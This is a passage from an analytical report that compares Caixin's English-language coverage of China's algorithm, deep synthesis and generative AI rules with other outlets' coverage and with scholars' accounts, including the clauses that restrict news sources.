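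Later statements from officials also support Sheehan. The Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) that a Mercedes-Benz virtual assistant had "passed the review of multiple national authorities" and was "approved for operation". The following February, city officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A company that only had to notify the government would not need to wait that long.

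Companies seem to see the filing as a barrier too. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), a Chinese-edition report on an AI law proposed by Zhejiang University scholars, mentions businesses' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many advance procedures.

Zhang's description better fits a lighter procedure for apps built on someone else's model. If an app only calls a model that has already completed its filing, the developer registers the app with the local office. Developers had registered 306 apps or features this way by November 2025.

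For a chatbot open to the public, then, "green light" was a good description, and more informative than Caixin's "register" in July. The limit missing from the July report is also less important for chatbot makers in light of Bit Wise's findings, because officials apply the phrase about public opinion to all typical chatbots and image generators, and reportedly even to some products meant only for businesses. The limit could still have mattered to companies with more specialised services.

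Some companies also needed a licence. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to a second note by Han Kun. The store told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, and referred them to the deep synthesis provisions.

### Caixin's own opinion

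Caixin set out its own view in an editorial of 26 February 2024, *Catching Up in the Global AI Development and Regulation Race*. The editorial responded to OpenAI's announcement of Sora, which could generate videos up to a minute long, and to the European Union's upcoming AI Act, which Caixin called the world's first comprehensive law on AI. Caixin argued that China should develop and regulate AI in parallel, so that each supported the other.

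This is very close to the "equal emphasis on development and security" in Article 3 of the interim measures, so the free text of the editorial does not challenge official policy. The editorial also says that China must "catch up" in regulation as well as in technology. China already had three sets of binding AI rules, all of which Caixin had reported, so the remark makes more sense as a comparison with the EU's single, comprehensive law, which China did not have.

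Caixin's *Refining the Rules of AI* (2026) is almost certainly a staff editorial, though the individual writer is unknown. Caixin Global published the English version in July 2026 under the label "Opinion". The free part of that page names no author, so it doesn't show whether the view is Caixin's or an outside contributor's. Caixin had published the Chinese original two days earlier, also without a byline, in Caixin Weekly's column 财新观察 ("Caixin Observation"). The column's web address contains the word "editorial", and other articles in it are unsigned too, whereas Caixin's news report on the Zhejiang proposal names both of its reporters.

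The Chinese edition's summary says that resolving the disputes AI causes is essentially a matter of improving how human society governs itself. The English edition's summary does not mention disputes and says that the faster AI advances, the more precise its regulation must become.

More of the Chinese text is free to read. Both editions open with that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The Chinese text then reports that business leaders said AI was changing financial services but also raised problems of ethics, model safety and data governance. The free part concludes that AI is new and needs better rules and stronger governance.

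The same column discussed AI twice more that summer and autumn. In August, Caixin's *积极探寻AI时代个人信息保护良策* (2026) warned that AI makes personal information harder to protect because it interacts with users so often. In September, Caixin's *与其呼吁减速 不如严守AI安全底线* (2026) argued that holding firmly to a minimum standard of safety was better than calling for AI development to slow down. It said that a well-designed system of governance would leave room for mistakes now and let AI develop further in future.

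## How did Caixin's framing differ from that of other outlets and of scholars?

The free parts of Caixin's reports present the algorithm provisions as a blow to big technology companies and the interim measures as new duties for them. They do not mention political control of content, which most of the other outlets compared here raised within a few sentences. The contrast is clear for January 2022 but weaker for July 2023, when only two sentences of Caixin's report were free and *Fortune* began its report in a similar way.

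### January 2022

Three paragraphs of Caixin's article on the algorithm provisions are free to read, including one that its newsletter reprinted. The table below compares them with the first three paragraphs of each of three reports from 4 January. Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022) ran in China Daily. Tang's *China Rolls Out New Rules to Curb AI Algorithm Abuse* (2022) ran in Yicai Global, the English service of a Shanghai business news outlet. *Beijing’s cyber watchdog issues new data and algorithm rules* ran in The China Project, an American news site about China.

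| Report | Who is affected | Reason given | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance; consumers | A campaign against the internet sector's power | None |
| Xinhua | Providers of recommendation services | None | Illegal and harmful content, fake news, unauthorised sources |
| Tang (Yicai) | Individuals, organisations, consumers | Good practice and protection of rights | Influence on public opinion, fake news, limits on news sources |
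| The China Project | Platform companies, their users and employees | Protection from "rapacious behavior" by internet companies | A ban on "harmful" political information |

Caixin's was the only one of the four openings to name companies and the only one to leave out political content. Its focus on big tech was common abroad, though. The China Project wrote that the winter for platform companies was "only getting colder". Quartz described the rules as part of an effort to curb the power of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, treated them as part of China's antitrust drive. Xinhua and Yicai mentioned monopolies only as one banned practice among several. Caixin's English article therefore resembled foreign coverage more than Chinese coverage, as one might expect from a service for foreign readers. But Quartz also reported a political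 requirement, that platforms must "proactively spread positive energy".

Xinhua's report, by contrast, is five short paragraphs long and does not mention the right to switch off recommendations, which takes up Caixin's second paragraph. Someone who read only Xinhua would have taken the provisions for a content law with a clause on competition, while someone who read only Caixin's opening would have taken them for a consumer and competition law.

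The China Project came closest to describing both sides. It acknowledged the ban on political information, then argued that most of the rules protect users and employees and might appeal to people in the United States or Europe. "Most" slightly overstates the share, given that Kendra Schaefer estimated that half of the text tightened control of online content.

### July 2023

Caixin's report on the interim measures is compared here with three others. *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* (Confino, 2023) appeared in *Fortune* on the same day as Caixin's report. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) appeared a day earlier in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy. Teng's explainer for the news agency AFP came out in August, when the measures took effect, so Teng had a month longer than the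 others and could quote outside experts. The table covers each report's headline, subtitle and first two paragraphs.

| Report | Who is affected | Reason given | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin | Chinese tech giants and other providers | None | None |
| Confino (*Fortune*) | Public chatbots, Alibaba, Baidu, countries that might copy the rules | None | None |
| Jia and Wang (Pekingnology) | Providers, who face lighter rules than expected | To benefit from services like ChatGPT while keeping political security | "Political security", in the subtitle |
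| Teng (AFP) | Chinese AI companies | To stay in the AI race while keeping firm censorship | Censorship, in the first sentence |

*Fortune*'s first two paragraphs contain no more politics than Caixin's. In the third, Confino connected the security assessment with China's existing censorship, and in the fourth he quoted the requirement to follow socialist values. If *Fortune* had put a paywall in the same place as Caixin's, the two reports would look equally apolitical. The lack of political content before Caixin's paywall in July is therefore poor evidence about its priorities.

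More distinctively, Caixin's opening did not mention the softening of the draft. Jia and Wang put it in their headline, and Teng put it in the first sentence. Even Xinhua, the state news agency, emphasised help for the industry. *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023) described measures to boost the technology before it described the rules for providers.

Caixin correctly reported that seven agencies, including the CAC, issued the measures. Confino incorrectly wrote in *Fortune* that the CAC had drafted them and seven other agencies had approved them.

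### Information control and help for industry

Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan calls information control "a central goal of all three measures". The other main goals he identifies are to deal with AI's social, ethical and economic effects and to help China become the world leader in AI. He regards global leadership in *regulating* AI as a minor bonus.

Sheehan's evidence on the algorithm provisions is mostly historical. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he followed the term "algorithmic recommendation" back through state media to a dispute over Toutiao, a ByteDance app that used algorithms to choose each reader's news. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, soon replied that an era of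 algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017, its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, starting with an article titled "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content".

In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and the app replaced its default feed of social news with one that promoted the party's narratives. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. According to Sheehan, Toutiao was punished because it let an algorithm decide which stories to feature, whereas the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision.

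This history makes Caixin's emphasis in January 2022 look incomplete. Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably asked for the ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms, which was missing from the draft. Caixin led with a real concern, but one that entered the drafting late. Its first sentence also touches on the party's original worry by mentioning algorithms that "determine what users read". Caixin presented this power as a business model, while Sheehan saw it as a threat to the party's control of the news.

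Sheehan's account gives more support to Caixin's report on deepfakes. He found that Chinese regulators first saw deepfakes as a threat to privacy and to people's rights over their own likeness. In February 2019 someone replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video went viral. Two months later a legislative committee proposed banning the use of technology to fake a person's likeness. The consent rule that Caixin put first in December 2022 reflects this earlier concern, although the final provisions also contain the political requirements that Sheehan considers central.

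In May 2020 a research institute at Tencent, one of Caixin's shareholders, published a report calling the term "deepfakes" "amateur and unscientific" and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted Tencent's term, but Caixin's English headline used "deepfakes." This is a small sign that Tencent did not dictate Caixin's vocabulary, though an editor would have had good reason to avoid "deep synthesis" anyway, because few foreign readers would have understood it.

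The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang stresses how the rules help the industry. In her view, China's recent AI rules tell companies and investors that the government wants the technology to grow, and their leniency may give Chinese firms a temporary advantage. She told Teng that Chinese legislation was less strict than the European Union's but stricter than that of the United States. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, whom Teng also quoted, wrote that many of the strictest controls in the generative AI draft had given way to promoting innovation. Promoting innovation is compatible with Sheehan's third goal, so Sheehan and Zhang differ mainly in emphasis.

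Caixin's free reports on the publication of the three final texts do not reflect Sheehan's point about information control. They come closest to his second goal where they cover the consumer's right to switch off recommendations and the need for consent to alter someone's face. They do not reflect Zhang's argument either, and the "cornerstone" claim suggests the opposite. Caixin moved closer to her view in October 2023, when it wrote that Beijing had "lifted the floodgates" for AI services.

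### The clauses on news

Two of the three sets of rules restrict which news can circulate, and both could affect Caixin. Article 13 of the algorithm provisions bars recommendation services from spreading news released by organisations outside a range set by the state. The *Qilu Evening News* (2022), a Shandong newspaper, included this clause in its report of the CAC's announcement. Xinhua described it as a ban on information from "unauthorized sources". Tang wrote that providers could not issue news from "non-state-run institutions", which is a mistranslation, because the clause applies to outlets without official approval, whoever owns them.

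If Caixin is outside the permitted range, a news app that carries stories from many publications breaks the provisions whenever its algorithm shows someone a Caixin news story. The clause does not define the range, but the obvious candidate is the approved-source list. The CAC had dropped Caixin from that list about ten weeks before the date on the final provisions.

Article 6 of the deep synthesis provisions refers to that list more directly. In the Chinese text, anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis must take it from 稿源单位 (*gaoyuan danwei*, "source organisations"), the CAC's term for outlets on the list. This narrow clause would, for example, bar other websites from reposting a Caixin news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. The interim measures have no equivalent clause, and their Article 2 leaves the use of generative AI in news publishing to any separate state rules.

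The clauses probably had little added effect on Caixin, since other websites already could not republish its news. But the algorithm provisions extended the restriction to personalised feeds, where an outlet might otherwise find new readers. None of Caixin's free text on the three sets of rules mentions either clause or explains that Caixin was no longer on the list.

### Possible reasons for the omissions

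Caixin may have covered political content in the subscriber-only part of its January 2022 article. Schaefer's remark about content control, which appears in China Economic Review's digest of the article, probably comes from that part. However, China Economic Review credits Caixin with the story as a whole and does not give a source for the quotation.

Caixin's business readership is another possible reason. Alibaba shareholders would want to know first how the rules might affect the company's profits. This fits the "cornerstone" opening well, but Yicai also writes for business readers and mentioned public opinion in its second paragraph. Content controls are also a business matter for companies that must pay for moderators and testing.

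Lack of space could explain what the July 2023 report left out, as the comparison with *Fortune* suggests. It is a weaker explanation for the January 2022 report, because Xinhua fitted the main political requirements into a few lines. With three paragraphs available, Caixin chose to focus on the companies and their customers.

Censorship, or caution about it, is hard to rule out because the CAC had punished Caixin before. But the political clauses were not a forbidden subject. The *Qilu Evening News* put the ban on using algorithms to influence online opinion in its headline, and reported that misuse of algorithms posed a challenge to "ideological security". Criticising the clauses or discussing Caixin's own removal from the list would have been riskier than describing the clauses neutrally. Caution might explain why Caixin did not discuss its own position, but it is a weaker explanation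 for leaving out requirements that state media were publicising.

These explanations are compatible with one another, and the free text does not show which of them influenced Caixin's editors.

### Chinese and English readers

It is unknown whether Caixin told Chinese and foreign readers different things about these rules. A fair test would compare Chinese and English Caixin articles on the same event, but searches found no such pair for any of the three sets of rules. Comparing Caixin's English report with the *Qilu Evening News* would not answer the question, because two newspapers can differ for many reasons besides language.

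The 2016 censorship episode gives some reason to expect the English service to be more outspoken, but it involved a single article about Caixin itself. Caixin published its 2026 editorial on AI rules in both Chinese and English, but the editorial appeared years after the three sets of rules, and too little of the English text is free to read for a full comparison.

### Who used Caixin's reporting?

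China Economic Review is the only outlet found to have relayed Caixin's reporting on these rules by name, and it repeated the campaign framing along with the facts. The other outlets had little need for Caixin because the CAC publishes its rules online. Jia and Wang worked from the official texts, and Confino cited the CAC's website, CNN and PBS.

Sheehan does not name Caixin in the text of either of his papers, although he gives journalists a large role. He credits *Renwu*, a magazine from a state-owned publishing house, with a September 2020 investigation into how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. Advisers who worked on the algorithm provisions told him that this article and the public anger it caused led to the clause protecting workers. He may still draw on Caixin through the links in his papers. It is also unclear whether Zhang's academic work cites Caixin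 on these rules.
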